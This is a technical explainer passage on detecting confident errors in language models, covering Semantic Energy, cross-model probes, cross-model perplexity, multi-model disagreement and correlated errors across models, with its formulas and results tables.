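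The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and a 21-billion-parameter ERNIE model on TriviaQA and a set of Chinese factual questions. Across all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. When every sample agreed, between 14% and 44% of the answers were wrong. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions, while Semantic Energy had 0.59 to 0.67.

The improvement over chance is real but small. How much of it comes from the raw logits is unclear, because semantic entropy was the only baseline and ordinary token probabilities can also differ between unanimous answers. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the training loss doesn't fix the overall size of the logits, so any link between that size and the model's knowledge is a side effect of how the weights are initialized and regularized.

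### A second model reads the answer

The cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues adds evidence from a second model, the verifier. The verifier processes the question and the finished answer in one forward pass, without writing anything. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's hidden states, then gives the answer an error score $s_V$. The final score mixes this with the score $s_M$ from the answering model's own probe:

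$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\, s_V$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, using validation questions. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B, except when that model had written the answers, in which case it was Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows AUROCs on self-consistent errors.

| Answering model and training data | Own probe | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.87 |
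| Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Average of all models and sets, same set | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Average of all models and sets, other set | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The verifier helped most when the probes had to judge an unfamiliar kind of question. A comparison of four verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ suggests that part of the gain may come simply from using a more capable model. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

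| Verifier | Weight $\lambda$ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the largest verifier, the best weight was 1, so the final score used nothing from the answering model. A 72-billion-parameter model can probably answer many questions that a 7-billion-parameter one can't, so the result with the small Llama is better evidence that different models contribute different information. Its probe did slightly worse than the answering model's own, but combining the two worked better than using either alone.

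Tan and colleagues chose this approach because different models seldom seemed to repeat the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is encouraging for using one model to check the other, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. Testing that requires the share of all questions on which Llama repeats a wrong answer. If that share were 3%, for example, independent failures would produce an overlap of at most 3%, and 9.6% would be a strong association.

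A verifier can also be useful without any training. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let a second model read the answer and calculate how improbable it finds the tokens:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_V(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p_V$ is the verifier's probability for token $y_t$, given the question $x$ and the answer so far. For a one-token answer, this cross-model perplexity is 1.25 if the verifier gives the token a probability of 0.8, and 50 if it gives a probability of 0.02.

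On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own token probabilities. When OLMo-7B answered and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, checked, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. But when the same Qwen model checked Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions that came with a text, cross-model perplexity did worse than Llama's own perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.89.

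### Comparing the answers of several models

Another approach is to ask several models the same question. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Kimia Hamidieh explains that getting the same answer from ChatGPT repeatedly doesn't make it right, but a different answer from Claude or Gemini is a reason for doubt.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how similar the lists are. Let $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity among one model's answers and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. They define

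$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \bar s_{\text{own}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU}$$

AU, EU and TU stand for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, although a model's own answers can also vary because it lacks knowledge. If a model repeats one wrong answer, $\bar s_{\text{own}} = 1$ and AU is 0. If that answer's similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, EU and TU are both 0.6.

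The model's own consistency cancels out of the sum, which leaves $\text{TU} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}$. If the model's answers had varied, with $\bar s_{\text{own}} = 0.7$, TU would still be 0.6. The total therefore measures disagreement with other models rather than really combining two kinds of evidence.

The main experiment tested five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization. TU and AU each used ten answers, with two from each model for TU and all ten from one model for AU. TU had the higher average AUROC on every task. With all the results pooled, the AUROC was 0.746 for TU and 0.707 for AU.

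For Mistral 7B, the researchers compared TU with a longer list of baselines on eight question-answering tasks. TU averaged 0.72. The best baseline, which scores an answer by how close it is to the model's other answers, averaged 0.64, semantic entropy 0.58 and P(True) 0.49. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, TU scored 0.70 and AU 0.59 for GPT-4o, while TU scored 0.58 and AU 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

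The three largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA (questions about passages), and 0.13 on translation from German. Only the HotpotQA gain is reliable. The team used 100 prompts per task, and the models answered 91–97% of the CoQA and translation prompts correctly, so each AUROC on those tasks depends on only three to nine wrong answers.

The method suits questions with one right answer. Good summaries of the same text can differ widely, so disagreement between models doesn't mean any of them is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, TU averaged only 0.56. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but the models may also have learned the same misconceptions.

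Users most need a second signal when AU is low. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones, so disagreement revealed some of a model's consistent errors. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that noisy copies of a single model couldn't do this as well, because their answers would stay too close to the original's. MC dropout passes are copies of this kind. Separately trained networks can differ more, but they still share an error that comes from their data, as in the faulty thermometer example.

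### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model is most useful as a check if its errors are independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' errors are independent, using a leaderboard of 71 models that answered four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

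Random choice is a weak baseline because models that have nothing else in common can still choose the same tempting wrong option. Ding used a stricter baseline that preserves each model's preference for certain option letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 graduate-level science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when about five would be expected. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

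Voting doesn't remove errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models probably explain part of that gap. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one.

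Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on none of the questions or on a quarter of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 may reflect faulty official answers rather than real model errors.

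### How correlation hides errors

For yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong necessarily agree. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they are both wrong with probability

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how well one model can check another. The table applies the formula to two models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

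| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors that disagreement misses | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 78% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model exposes nine out of ten of the first model's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it misses 33% of them instead of 10%. Halving either the correlation or the second model's error rate would then reduce the share missed to 21%.

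Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. They compared the models' yes-or-no verdicts with those of probes on the models' hidden states, setting the thresholds so that both methods called the same number of claims true. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

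Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. That share is lower than the table suggests for a correlation of 0.28, partly because these probes were wrong about one time in five.

Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Hamidieh told MIT News that using models from different companies was the easiest way to get a suitable group. The probe results suggest that the checking model's accuracy matters at least as much as who made the model.

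### Costs and labelled data

The methods differ in what they need from the answering model, how much computation they add, and whether they require answers already marked right or wrong.

| Method | Needed from the answering model | Extra computation | Marked answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Yes |
| Semantic Energy | Logits | Several sampled answers | No |
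| Cross-model probe | Hidden states | One pass of a second model | Yes |
| Cross-model perplexity | Text of the answer | One pass of a second model | No |
| Disagreement between answers | Text of the answers | Ten answers from five models | No |

Users of a closed model can apply only the last two methods. Gorbett and Jana estimate that writing new answers takes ten to a hundred times as much computation per question as one pass over an existing answer. A system could therefore run one pass over every answer and use the results to choose the few questions for which it writes new answers.

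Methods that need no marked answers for training still need some for calibration. A cross-model perplexity of 50 can't be read as a probability, and choosing a threshold for a 5% error rate requires a sample in which the wrong answers are known. Marked answers from one subject may also work poorly for another. A classifier that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find errors shared by two models had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on and about 0.65 on new datasets.

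Some errors that two models share can be proved without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove 2% to 11% false. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.
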